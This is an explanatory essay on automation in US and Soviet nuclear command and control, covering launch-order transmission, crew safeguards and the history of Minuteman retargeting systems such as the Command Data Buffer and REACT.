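# Automated retargeting and launch-code transmission in nuclear command and control: what machines do and what people decide

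## What does nuclear command and control do, and what does it mean to automate part of it?

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and equipment by which a country's leaders learn of a nuclear attack, decide what to do, and direct their own nuclear forces. Specialists write "NC3" when they include communications. Nine states had roughly 12,200 nuclear weapons at the start of 2026, according to *World nuclear forces*, a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert. People must be able to fire those missiles at short notice and also prevent them from being fired by mistake.

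Machines have done part of this work since the 1950s. They detect launches, aim missiles and transmit orders, but governments have left the decision to launch to people. It is less clear how much the automation leaves for those people to decide.

Most of the public literature describes the US system, which consists of many separate systems rather than one central machine. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 on the ground, in the air and in space. The armed services added them piece by piece as new threats appeared, and Cortino and Murphy (2026) note in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that the result is commonly called a "patchwork".

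### What the system has to do

John Harvey, a former Pentagon official who worked on nuclear defence programmes, lists four functions of nuclear command and control in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (2019). First, the system must detect an attack and characterise it. Satellites pick up the heat of a rising missile within minutes of launch, and large ground radars pick up the missile itself some ten to twenty minutes after launch. The United States uses both, an approach called "dual phenomenology", because they work on different physical principles, so a fault in one should not appear in the other. Second, the system must bring the president, wherever the president is, and senior advisers into a conference to assess the attack and choose a response. Third, it must send the president's decision to the forces as an emergency action message, a short coded message that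 the crews can authenticate. Fourth, it must keep control of the surviving forces, including the ability to tell them to stop.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) sets out the Pentagon's list of five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. The list covers much the same ground as Harvey's but adds work done in quieter times. Of the additions, planning matters most for automation. Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, prepares strike options in advance, so people have made many of the choices about targets before a crisis begins. Shanahan, an Air Force lieutenant general, describes a launch as the end of a long process with many systems feeding into it, and objects to the popular picture of one dramatic act by a head of state. He says the process may run for weeks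 or shrink to a few minutes.

The orders go to three kinds of force. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America* counts about 400 missiles on alert in underground silos. These can launch quickly but cannot move to avoid an attack. Fourteen submarines carry up to 20 missiles each and are very hard to find at sea. Bombers are the slowest of the three and the only ones a commander can call back after they set off.

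### Always and never

Every part of nuclear command and control must meet two competing demands. Positive control is the assurance that the weapons will work when the proper authority orders their use. Negative control is the assurance that nobody will use them otherwise, whether by accident, by mistake or without permission. The political scientist Peter Feaver named the pair the "always/never problem".

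A measure that helps with one half often hurts the other. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, gives the permissive action link, a lock built into a weapon that stops anyone arming it without the right code, as the best-known example of negative control. While communications hold, the lock barely hinders an authorized launch, because the leadership can send the code with the order. Once an attack has cut the links, a crew may be unable to arm a weapon that its government wants to use. If the government hands out the codes beforehand, crews can launch without it. Narang describes withholding the codes as an arrangement that fails safe and handing them out beforehand as one that fails deadly.

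Scholars used to sort countries into one type or the other. Narang thinks this overlooks timing, because every state at some point gives the people who hold its weapons the physical ability to use them, and states differ in when they do so. British submarines carry everything their crews need to launch. China, as far as outsiders can tell, would wait until very late, perhaps until after a nuclear weapon had hit it. Pakistan probably keeps tight control in peacetime and loosens it early in a crisis. Arceneaux (2023) argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that giving lower-level commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons this early in a crisis raises the risk of unintended escalation, even if neither side has crossed a declared red line.

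The US military quantifies part of the "always" side. A 2020 Strategic Command instruction, examined in the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), requires an estimate of the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message and take every step needed to commit a weapon. Automation appeals to planners partly because it can raise that probability. A faster or better-protected channel gives real orders another way to get through, but depending on how engineers build it, it may do the same for false orders.

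### Why anyone would want to automate

A second strike is retaliation by a country that has suffered a nuclear attack. If both sides are sure they can deliver one, neither has much to gain by striking first, and Cold War deterrence relied heavily on that assurance.

A second strike requires that some weapons survive, along with some way of ordering their use. Submarines do much to meet the first requirement, and Harvey points out that they allow a president to ride out an attack instead of firing the silo missiles before enemy warheads reach them. They help less with the second, because US practice requires an order from the president or a successor, and the president can be killed. In Harvey's account, the attack that most strained Cold War planners was a low-flying cruise missile launched at Washington from a quiet submarine near the east coast, followed at once by an attack on the silos.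 A massed missile strike from Russia would have given about thirty minutes' warning, but this attack might give almost none, and Harvey writes that "we never adequately solved this problem."

In a decapitation strike, an attacker tries to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their nuclear forces. A government that fears such a strike can plan to launch on warning, which means launching on sensor evidence before any weapon has landed. It can also authorize subordinates in advance to launch in stated circumstances, which is called pre-delegation. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this in one form or another. A third option is to build machinery that keeps working when the leaders cannot. These options overlap. The Soviet Perimeter system, which would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker, combined the last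 two.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that, in general, the less a state trusts its ability to retaliate, the more risk it will accept from automation. A state confident that it can retaliate has less to gain from extra speed and more reason to worry about accidents. The idea is plausible, but they argue it from theory and a few cases, mainly the Soviet Union. They count the United States among the secure states that would rather leave things as they are, yet from 1963 to 1991 it kept rockets ready to broadcast launch orders in case its other links failed. This probably doesn't refute the theory, because a rocket that repeats a president's order automates fairly little. But it suggests that the United States also feared losing its ability to retaliate, and that this fear can lead states to build quite different machines.

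### Automated, autonomous, and the loop

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) first defines autonomy, in its simplest form, as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. It then criticizes the use of the word for three separate things: how complex the machine is, how it relates to its operator, and which task it performs. A machine's complexity does not determine how much it does unsupervised. A landmine, for example, is simple but can kill someone without human supervision.

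Writers usually distinguish automated from autonomous systems by their complexity, as John Borrie does in a chapter on Cold War lessons in Boulanin (2019), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. An automated system follows prescriptive rules and cannot depart from them, while an autonomous one senses its surroundings, makes some assessment of them and selects an action to suit. Borrie finds little autonomy in Cold War nuclear systems, and compares even the Soviet arrangement for retaliation to an automated telephone exchange. Other writers use the terms more loosely, and there is no agreed boundary between them.

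Software also differs in how it gets its rules. In rule-based software, people write the rules, such as one that sounds an alarm when a reading exceeds a set value. Horowitz and colleagues observe that airliners, nuclear power stations and nuclear forces have all used such programs for decades. These programs are dependable in conditions their programmers foresaw but perform poorly in others. Machine-learning programs instead extract patterns from a large body of examples. They can detect things that no engineer could have written a rule for, but an adversary may be able to fool them with doctored inputs. They also have no examples of a surprise nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed country to learn from. Improving the programs does not remove this last problem, which also affects people who write rules by hand, since they too have to guess what such an attack would look like.

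The operator's relation to the machine has its own vocabulary:

- With a human *in the loop*, the machine stops and waits, and nothing further happens until a person acts.
- With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself unless a person steps in to stop it.
- With a human *out of the loop* (or "off the loop"), the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

Phrases like "human out of the loop" mean little unless one specifies the task. Scharre and Horowitz note that a toaster and a mine both run with the human out of the loop, but only the mine is a concern. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, goes further and argues that the idea of the loop suited simple, linear systems and is no longer useful now that military systems are so complex. That seems right for attack warning, where many sensors and networks shape what a commander sees. It is less persuasive for the launch itself,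 where one can still identify the step at which someone has to act. But a person at that step may not be exercising much judgment. Bruce Blair, a former Air Force officer cited by Borrie in Boulanin's volume, argued that crews in a bunker who follow preset instructions are really part of an automated system.

### Four jobs for a machine

The effect of automation depends on which of four jobs a machine does in this chain: sensing an attack, aiming a weapon, carrying an order, or deciding to launch.

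| Job | Example | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Early-warning satellites and radars | Detects a possible launch and alerts operators | Judge whether the attack is real |
| Aim | Rapid retargeting of US and Russian missiles | Changes the target that a missile will strike | Choose the targets and order the change |
| Carry an order | US and Soviet communication rockets | Broadcasts the launch order by radio | Give the order |
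| Decide | No confirmed case; Perimeter comes nearest | By several accounts, checks for nuclear explosions and for contact with the leadership | Switch the system on beforehand; make the final choice in the bunker |

Borrie compares nuclear command and control to a dumb-bell, which fits the table quite well. One weight is detection and warning, the other is everything that follows a decision, and both are heavily automated. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which people have so far done. Borrie advises against connecting the two automated parts directly, without people assessing and deciding in between.

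In practice, sensing and assessment overlap. If engineers program a warning screen to read "missile strike" when the satellite has measured only a flash, they have moved some of the assessment into the sensing. Horowitz and colleagues reason that when machines shorten the time between order and launch, leaders gain minutes to think, but there are fewer steps at which someone could catch an accident.

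The same three writers list rapid retargeting and communication rockets among the functions that command systems had already automated. They note that some of this automation has caused no controversy and some a great deal, though they do not say which group each example belongs to. They single out two cases as troubling: a Soviet false alarm in 1983, which involved sensing, and "dead-hand" systems, which would release or pass on launch authority after the leaders' death and so involve deciding. Aiming weapons and carrying orders have drawn less argument, but that does not prove they are harmless. The paper also warns that the ability to retarget a whole arsenal quickly could make an accidental or unauthorised launch much worse.

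### How much outsiders can know

The evidence for all of this is thin and uneven. Narang calls command systems one of a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets, because an enemy who had mapped one might be able to paralyse the entire force. Analysts therefore tend to infer a country's arrangements from its general strategy. Narang acknowledges doing this too, and the placing of China and Pakistan above depends on it. The record is fullest for the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Even there, much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from interviews with retired Soviet officers and officials. They disagree about how automatic it was, and some say the Soviet Union never put a dead-hand system into service.

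The gap is wider for present-day systems. In 2019, Borrie thought it would be surprising if militaries were not already applying machine learning to early warning. In 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its command systems. So little is public that both could be right. Secrecy also prevents states from checking what their rivals have done to their command systems. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia Pacific*, this is why strategic arms control agreements leave the subject out.

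## How does a US launch order reach a missile, and which steps need a person?

Former commanders, launch officers and technicians have publicly described most of the steps that take a US launch order from the president to a Minuteman III, the only missile in the US silos. People have to act at three points. The president decides whether to launch. Officers in a command centre confirm that the speaker is the president and draft the order. Crews in underground launch control centres then check that the order is genuine and turn their keys. Each centre has two officers, who monitor a group of missiles and can launch them. Machines carry the order from place to place and run the launch once the keys have turned.

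The published accounts agree on that outline but differ on some basic details. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, says the "football", the briefcase of war plans that a military aide carries near the president, contains communications equipment. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes a briefcase with no such equipment. Both sources know the subject well. Knight-Boyle, a researcher at the Federation of American Scientists, interviewed former senior officials, and Blair was a Minuteman launch officer before he campaigned against nuclear weapons.

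### The president decides

The president must explicitly authorize any use of US nuclear weapons, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*. Only the president can give the order, and it needs no one else's approval. Knight-Boyle traces the rule to a 1948 policy paper and finds that it rests mostly on tradition, with legal support from the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief.

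If sensors pick up a possible attack, officers set up an emergency conference over secure lines. They bring in increasingly senior people, and finally the president if the threat still looks real. Once the president wants to discuss a nuclear strike, the call becomes a formal "nuclear decision conference". The officer in charge of the Pentagon's war room, the National Military Command Center, runs the conference, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options. The president can pick a prepared option, ask the planners for a new one, or wait.

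Advisers can argue with the president but have no vote, and they may not be on the line. Blair reports that in exercises and in real incidents, some involving North Korean missiles, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes the president and the head of Strategic Command were the only two on the call. He writes that in the most urgent cases, the briefing may last 30 seconds and the president may have six minutes or less to decide.

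Blair calls the response to an apparent attack "a rote enactment of a prepared script". Officers at every level work through checklists and expect the president to approve retaliation. The procedure narrows the president's choice in somewhat the way a program would, although no machine decides anything.

### Officers confirm who is speaking and write the order

The president carries a card, nicknamed the "biscuit", with a code that proves the president's identity but cannot fire the weapons. Staff in the war room issue a challenge, the president answers from the card, and the check takes a few seconds.

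Accounts conflict on whether anyone else has to confirm the order. According to a Brookings reference sheet (2020), the secretary of defense "or other official" generally verifies that the order came from the president. Blair says the secretary has no such role, and he is probably right. Knight-Boyle also assigns the check to the command centre, and one reform Blair discusses would require the secretary to confirm any order for first use of nuclear weapons, which would be largely redundant if the secretary already did so. The "other official" Brookings mentions may be the officer on duty.

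According to Blair, the war room staff listen to the conference and start preparing the launch order while the president is still choosing. After the identity check, they complete it as an emergency action message and send it. Knight-Boyle says this takes one minute, while Blair says it takes a couple of minutes.

The message goes straight to the crews of the missiles, submarines and bombers, rather than down through the ranks, where each commander could hold it up. Generals outside the war room receive it at the same moment as the crews. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, says the design is meant to "speedily enable, not block" the use of the weapons. The officers who draft the message matter more than their clerical task suggests, because they are the last people in the chain who both handle the order and know how it came about.

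### Machines carry the message

Larsen (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, recounts that planners in the 1950s meant to alert the bomber bases over commercial telephone lines and long-range radio. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles until the early 1990s, then leased its own telephone lines. A senior controller at headquarters could pick up a red handset and speak to every alert post at once, and the crews pressed a button to confirm they had heard. This description comes from *Missile Combat Crew Selection and Training* (University of Arkansas Press), which draws mainly on Mitch Cannon, a retired Air Force chief master sergeant.

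The Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS) does the same job with computers. Oakes explains in *New construction begins at Offutt, SACCS to receive new home* that it relays emergency action messages and targeting information to Air Force units in the field. Contractors delivered the first version in 1965, and it became fully operational in January 1968, according to Task & Purpose's *US nuclear forces have quietly kissed their floppy disks goodbye*. For about twenty years, the launch control centres could do little on the system except receive messages. An upgrade between 1986 and 1988 let them also send messages, and the system took its present name in 1993.

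SACCS later became famous for its old hardware. It ran on 8-inch floppy disks until June 2019, when the Air Force moved it to solid-state storage (Insinna, *The US nuclear forces' Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*, C4ISRNET). The IBM computer at its core had run without interruption for more than 40 years when the Air Force began building a new data centre for it in Nebraska.

SACCS is a modest form of automation because it only delivers messages that people write and other people check. Horowitz and colleagues, who worry about automation elsewhere in nuclear forces, list the quick delivery of leaders' orders among the benefits of automation.

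The United States can send launch orders over land lines and undersea cables, by radio, through satellites and by way of aircraft, so it does not depend on any one link. Until 1991 it could also use communication rockets. Larsen attributes this variety partly to the physics of radio. Some frequency bands carry more data, some are less affected by the disturbances that follow a nuclear explosion, and only a few are useful to a submerged submarine. He also attributes it to the Air Force and Navy first building networks that could reach only their own forces.

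Sources disagree on how many systems resulted. Larsen puts the number at up to 160, "depending on who you ask and how they count". Gebara (2026), in *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, told Congress that there were more than 150 and that the Department of the Air Force managed about three-quarters of them. Cortino and Murphy count individual components instead and find more than 250.

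Minuteman launch control centres have emergency receivers meant to work even in a nuclear attack. The Air Force installed the last of the 50 identical systems in December 2005, completing a programme that took more than seven years and cost over $250 million. *Product center finishes $250 million comm program* (Fox, 2005) describes two kinds of radio in each system. The satellite radio has its antenna above ground in a 40,000-pound steel shelter, which engineers designed to withstand a nearby nuclear blast. The very-low-frequency radio has its antenna underground, and the Air Force expected it to survive a direct hit. The announcement lists the satellite radio as nearly 300 percent more reliable than the accepted standard and the very-low-frequency radio as more than 2,200 percent more reliable, but these figures mean little without the standard itself.

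Gebara reports that the Pentagon also moved in 2025 from the Milstar satellites, a 1980s design, to a newer generation called Advanced Extremely High Frequency. Work has begun on the generation after that under a $2.4 billion contract, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Awards $2.4B Contract for New Nuclear Command and Control Satellites*.

### A crew checks the message and turns the keys

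Missile crews judge an emergency action message by its contents, regardless of who or what delivered it. According to an old crew maxim recorded by University of Arkansas Press, if the site cook brings a message down with lunch and it proves genuine, the crew acts on it. In practice, the messages come over approved links. Adding a link doesn't change how crews test a message, which helps explain how the United States could keep adding links without loosening negative control.

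Crews used to copy a voice message by hand onto a printed template, look for missing or garbled parts, and ask another source to repeat them. The current console, REACT, which also speeds up retargeting, does much of this clerical work for them. It pieces together what has arrived over the separate links, corrects errors and displays the result. It also passes some of the data directly to the equipment the crew uses for targeting and launch.

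The officers still check for themselves that the message is genuine. They open a safe with two combination locks, one for each officer, and compare codes in the message with sealed material that nobody may view until it is needed. If the codes match, they set the missiles to the plan in the order and unlock them. At the time stated in the order, the officers turn their keys together.

The crew's key turn counts as one "vote" to launch. Five crews share control of each squadron of 50 missiles, and the missiles launch when two crews have voted. Blair estimates that a crew could finish its checklist in a little over a minute, and that all 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order.

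### What each safeguard prevents

The two-person rule means that no individual can act alone at any critical point. One officer cannot open the safe alone because the other has the second combination, and both must turn keys at the same moment to cast the crew's launch vote. The rule protects against someone who is disturbed, under threat or mistaken. The Air Force also tries to keep such people out of the job by screening every crew member under a Personnel Reliability Program. A death in the family, bad debts or a prescription that causes drowsiness can take an officer off duty until the problem has passed.

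Two officers might still conspire or make the same mistake, so a launch also needs a second crew, which sits in a different launch control centre and checks the message independently. The Air Force set the requirement at two of the five crews, which also serves positive control. Knight-Boyle points out that six of the ten officers could refuse and the missiles would still launch. Requiring three or four votes would make a wrongful launch even harder, but it would also make a proper launch less certain when an attack has destroyed some of the posts.

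Coded locks guard against a larger conspiracy. The war room and its alternates hold the unlock codes until a launch order goes out. If all ten officers in a squadron agreed to start a war on their own, they would have the keys but not the codes to unlock the missiles.

Crews can also try to stop a launch. *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description*, from University of Arkansas Press, describes a switch beside the commander's console for a command that inhibits launch. Safety rules required instant access to that switch. The equipment described dates from around 1968, but crews in later decades still tested the command every day.

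Knight-Boyle concludes that a launch without a presidential order is extremely unlikely. In line with that conclusion, reform proposals have shifted from preventing an unauthorized launch to preventing an unwise first strike by a president, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*.

### No crew judges whether the order is wise

When the codes match, the officers know that an authorized command centre sent the message. None of the checks tests whether the president gave the order, whether it is lawful or whether there is a good reason for it, so the officers take these things on trust. Knight-Boyle explains that they have little choice, because officers underground have almost no information about why the order came or whether the country is under attack. US military law requires them to refuse an illegal order, but it gives them no way to recognize one from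 a launch control centre.

Their training discourages the question anyway. Trainees complete 25 to 30 simulator sessions before they reach their bases, and the Air Force then tests them on war orders at least once a month. According to the University of Arkansas Press account, the standard "demanded that actions be automatic". The telephone line from Strategic Air Command carried speech in one direction only. According to the walk-through, crews had no need to reply and simply carried out the order.

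This fits Blair's argument that crews who follow preset instructions in a bunker are part of an automated system. It also suggests that the crews are there to protect against machine failures, forged messages and one another. A faulty circuit, for example, cannot open a safe with two locks or compare a message with a sealed card. The crews do not protect against a bad decision, and if they tried to, the president could no longer be sure that an order would be carried out.

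The senior officers in the war room and the head of Strategic Command are the people who might stop a bad decision, because they see the warning data and hear the president. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, said in November 2017 that he could refuse an illegal order, according to ABC7 Chicago's *What does Trump's 'nuclear button' really mean*. General Robert Kehler, a former head of the command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called for a strike without warning, he would ask what was going on and whether vital national interests were at stake. In his view, the officer's duty is to say "we need more information" rather than to say no.

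Blair was not reassured, because the war room sends the order directly to the crews. The head of Strategic Command may therefore see the finished message only when the crews do, and a message cancelling the order would almost certainly arrive too late. Blair also noted that the generals spoke of refusing an illegal order but not a terrible one, and did not say what would make an order illegal.

Which of them is right depends largely on how much time there is. If a president calls when no attack seems to be under way, nothing forces the officers to hurry, and Kehler's questions could bring in advisers and take hours. If missiles seem to be on the way, the procedure pushes everyone to finish within minutes, and Blair's doubts are more convincing. The outcome doesn't depend in either case on a technical safeguard like those that bind the crews.

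Senior officials have twice tried to improvise a check on the president's power to order a launch. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, told officers to check with him or the secretary of state before acting on a launch order from President Nixon. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers in the command system to call him if a nuclear order came. Knight-Boyle observes that the officers would not have been obliged to follow either instruction.

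### If the ground posts are lost

Aircraft can take over from each of the main ground posts. The Air Force's E-4B can stand in for the Pentagon's war room, and the Navy's E-6B for Strategic Command's operations centre in Nebraska. According to the Department of Defense's handbook, one E-4B is always ready to take off within minutes, and it moves between bases at random so that an enemy cannot predict its location. Cortino and Murphy write that at least one is always in the air, but the handbook is the safer source.

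The E-6B aircraft can relay a presidential order to submarines, bombers and launch control centres. It also carries the Airborne Launch Control System, which lets Air Force officers on board launch Minuteman missiles if the underground crews cannot. The officers cannot take over missiles that the ground crews still control. People therefore still control the launch keys even if the ground posts are lost.

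The Air Force uses this system for a real launch about once a year. On 5 November 2025, a crew aboard an E-6B launched an unarmed Minuteman III from California, and its re-entry vehicle flew about 4,200 miles to a test range in the Marshall Islands. Waller writes in *GT 254* that twice a year the crews also rehearse every step short of turning the key.

Both aircraft are near the end of their working lives. Gebara reports that the Air Force is developing the E-4C to replace the E-4B, with flight tests under way since August 2025. In November 2025 the Pentagon also made the Air Force responsible for replacing the E-6B as an airborne command post, a mission with the Cold War name "Looking Glass". That replacement is still being planned.

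### Submarines and bombers

A submarine receives the same kind of order, but everyone who must agree to the launch is on board. The captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the firing key, and a launch reportedly needs four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. The missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order. Blair says that if an order arrived when the alert level had not already risen, the submarines would surface to confirm it. The published accounts of the silo crews include no similar pause for confirmation.

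Bombers are the only forces a commander can recall, and they leave the most time to reconsider. They are not loaded with nuclear weapons in peacetime, so crews would first have to prepare them. The bombers would then need about eight hours to fly from US bases to near the borders of their target countries.

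## How are missiles retargeted, and who chooses the target?

People choose the targets of US nuclear missiles, but aiming the missiles is mostly automated. In the 1960s, retargeting one missile took a team of technicians most of a day at the silo. Since the 1970s, crews have been able to send new target data by cable from a launch control centre, and they can switch a missile within seconds to a target already in its memory. Russia can reportedly do the same from its command posts. In 1994, the United States and Russia pledged to stop aiming missiles at each other in peacetime, and the main objection to these "detargeting" pledges is that they can be reversed so quickly.

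### What a missile has to know

A Minuteman navigates by inertial guidance, which uses no outside signal that an enemy could jam. *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024) explains the method. Gyroscopes hold a small platform in a fixed orientation while the missile turns around it, and accelerometers on the platform measure the missile's acceleration. The computer adds up acceleration over time to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get position. It compares that position with the planned path and swivels the engine nozzles to correct any error. The engines burn only for the first few minutes of the roughly 35-minute flight, and the warhead coasts the rest of the way.

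The missile therefore needs all its information about the target before launch. Besides the target's coordinates, its computer needs the silo's exact position, the direction in which the missile's platform points, and a set of numbers that describe the path from that silo to that target. For a target a quarter of the way round the world, an error of one-sixtieth of a degree in direction puts the warhead almost two kilometres to one side, which is far outside the Minuteman III's accuracy of about 200 metres.

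Technicians set the direction of the first Minuteman, which entered service in 1962, by turning the missile in its silo. They used the North Star as a reference. Because the star isn't visible from inside a silo, surveyors measured the angles between it and three concrete monuments outside, sighted the nearest monument through a tube from inside the silo, and used further measurements to transfer the angle into the silo. An optical instrument then shone a beam through a window in the missile onto a mirror on the guidance platform, which turned until the mirror reflected the beam straight back. Major Lance Adkins of Air Force Space Command notes in *ICBM Command and Control* that changing the target required turning both the missile and the instrument.

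The Minuteman II and III eliminated this job. Their platform had a rotating mirror, so the platform could turn to the new direction while the instrument stayed in place. The platform also had a gyrocompass, which finds north from the Earth's rotation. Engineers added it as a backup, and it later became the main reference.

The target data still travelled by road. According to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, an article on a history website, Strategic Air Command prepared a tape at its headquarters in Omaha, and a team took it to the silo to replace the old one. This took 16 to 24 hours for one missile and 45 days for the whole force. The delay hardly mattered while the war plan was a single huge strike on fixed targets, but it became a problem under "flexible response", a strategy that called for missiles able to cover any target. Even in peacetime, one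 wing in Wyoming had to retarget up to 22 missiles a month as part of maintaining their guidance systems.

### Retargeting by cable

In 1973 the Air Force began installing the Improved Launch Control System, starting at the same Wyoming base. Adkins explains that launch control centres needed it to use "remote data change", a feature of the new Minuteman III that lets the missile accept new target data over the cable. The combination became known as the Command Data Buffer. Headquarters could now send coordinates to the base or directly to a crew. A computer calculated the trajectory, and the cable carried the results to the missile.

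Adkins credits the earlier Minuteman II with remote retargeting, while Nuclear Companion dates it to the Command Data Buffer. The Minuteman II could store six targets, compared with four for the Minuteman III. Both accounts may be right, because choosing remotely among stored targets is easier than writing a new one into the missile and may have come first.

Once a signal on the cable could change a missile's target, the cable needed better protection. The original network had no encryption. It relied on a tough casing filled with pressurised air, which set off an alarm if the cable was cut. According to Adkins, farm equipment was more likely to cut it than a spy. The new system encrypted the traffic and added a check to every change of target, in which a second launch control centre continually checks the data as the first transmits them. If there is a mismatch, the change aborts and the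 crews have to find out why.

This guards against sabotage and garbled data. It would probably not catch a planner's mistake, because if headquarters sent the wrong coordinates, both centres would be checking the same wrong numbers. Horowitz and colleagues use the engineering term "tight coupling" for systems in which one action triggers the next and leaves people little time to step in. The tape system was less tightly coupled. People had most of a day to notice an error, and several of them handled the tape on its way to the silo. The Command Data Buffer replaced much of that time and handling with encryption and automatic comparison, which is a good exchange for preventing tampering but less clearly so for catching honest mistakes.

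### REACT and the mobile missiles

By the mid-1980s Strategic Air Command wanted to retarget even faster. In its August 1986 statement of need, which Nuclear Companion summarises, it cited shorter reaction times and the growing number of mobile Soviet targets. The Soviet SS-24 missile travelled by rail and the SS-25 by truck, so a US missile might be aimed at a place its target had already left. Engineers had also added one device after another to the launch control centres, and in a second statement, in November 1987, the command warned of "task saturation" and confusion among crews in a crisis.

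REACT, short for Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting, addressed both complaints. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)* describes its two main parts. The weapon system control element monitors and controls the missiles, which includes retargeting them. The higher authority communications/rapid message processing element collects messages from headquarters and passes instructions to the weapon system control element. The two officers, who used to sit 12 feet apart, now sit side by side at one console.

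The Air Force installed REACT in 50 launch control centres, most of which were using it by the end of July 1996. *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*, a page on a Minuteman history site, puts the cost at $632 million, FAS puts it at $650 million, and Nuclear Companion gives both $632 million and $640 million. These figures differ by less than three percent, probably because they are estimates made at different stages.

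REACT came late as a way to hit mobile missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev had confined the rail missiles to their garrisons in 1991. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) reports that by 1997 Russia could afford to keep only one or two regiments of truck missiles hidden in the field, and that about 40 other regiments sat in garages at fixed locations.

Even against mobile missiles, a faster console solves only part of the problem. Somebody first has to find the truck carrying the missile, and the truck may drive off during the half hour or so that the warhead takes to arrive. *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System* claims that REACT lets the United States use nuclear missiles like artillery, shifting them from one target to the next over days or weeks. This fairly describes what the console can do, but the missiles can be used this way only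 if intelligence locates new targets quickly enough.

### Do the reported times fit together?

| System | One missile, new target | Whole force |
|---|---|---|
| Tapes, 1960s | 16 to 24 hours | 45 days |
| Command Data Buffer, 1970s | 25 minutes (Nuclear Companion); 30 or 40 minutes (FAS) | About 20.5 hours |
| REACT, 1990s | Half the earlier time (*Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*); "a few minutes" (FAS) | Under 10 hours |

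The Air Force's estimate of 20.5 hours to retarget the whole force roughly matches the figure of 25 minutes per missile, but not the longer figure of 30 or 40 minutes. With the Command Data Buffer, each squadron could retarget only one of its 50 missiles at a time, but all the squadrons could work in parallel, so the whole force would take as long as one squadron. Fifty missiles would take just under 21 hours at 25 minutes each, and 25 to 33 hours at 30 or 40 minutes each.

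The same calculation works for REACT if it halved the time, since fifty missiles at 12 minutes each take 10 hours. If "a few minutes" means five, the whole force would take a little over four hours. That is under 10 hours, but the Air Force would be unlikely to advertise 10 if it could retarget everything in four.

FAS was most likely measuring something narrower. It compares the time for certain "tasks", which may be the officers' work at the console and not the complete target change. It also describes the improvement in the future tense, so the figure may be a forecast. *The Minuteman III legacy*, an Air Force article by Payne, says that REACT "significantly shortened" retargeting but gives no numbers.

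The complete change takes longer than the console work partly because, according to Adkins, REACT automated what the old consoles did but left the cables unchanged. The cable network dates from the early 1960s and carries 1.3 kilobits a second, and encryption slows it further. The cables cannot explain all of the extra time, because the entire memory of the Minuteman III's computer at the time was roughly 340,000 bits, which the network could carry in under five minutes at its nominal rate, and target data fill only part of that memory. Calculating the path, checking the data and turning the platform presumably take up much of the remaining time.

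Adkins describes a study of speeding up retargeting with fibre-optic cable, which could have sent the data to a whole wing in a fraction of a second. Replacing the more than 32,000 miles of cable in the ground would have cost around $2 billion.

### Planners choose, machines calculate

The Department of Defense describes in its handbook how targets are chosen. The president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons are for, the secretary of defense turns it into planning policy, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff gives commanders more detailed instructions. Strategic Command and the regional commands then nominate, vet and select targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency assesses how well each target would withstand a nuclear explosion, using engineering models that range from very simple to very detailed. Planners match weapons to targets and set the aim points, sometimes placing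 one so that a single weapon damages several targets.

Much of this is arithmetic. The handbook defines the probability of arrival as the product of three others: that the weapon works, that it survives until launch, and that it gets through the defences. Multiplying the result by the probability that an arriving weapon does enough damage gives the "damage expectancy":

damage expectancy = reliability × survival before launch × penetration × probability of damage

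Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile is 90 percent reliable, has an 80 percent chance of surviving until launch, faces no defences, and has a 90 percent chance of destroying what it hits. The damage expectancy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.9, or about 65 percent. If planners think that is too low, they can assign a second weapon, which raises it to about 88 percent if the two succeed or fail independently. A computer can repeat this calculation for thousands of targets, but the result depends on judgments it cannot make about how much damage is enough and whether a target belongs on the list.

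According to Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026), a specialist unit, the 625th Strategic Operations Squadron, then turns the plan into targeting data and verifies them. The data go to the bases on discs under two-person control. Changes can also arrive as a message over SACCS or by satellite, and the console can take the data directly from the message, so nobody has to retype them.

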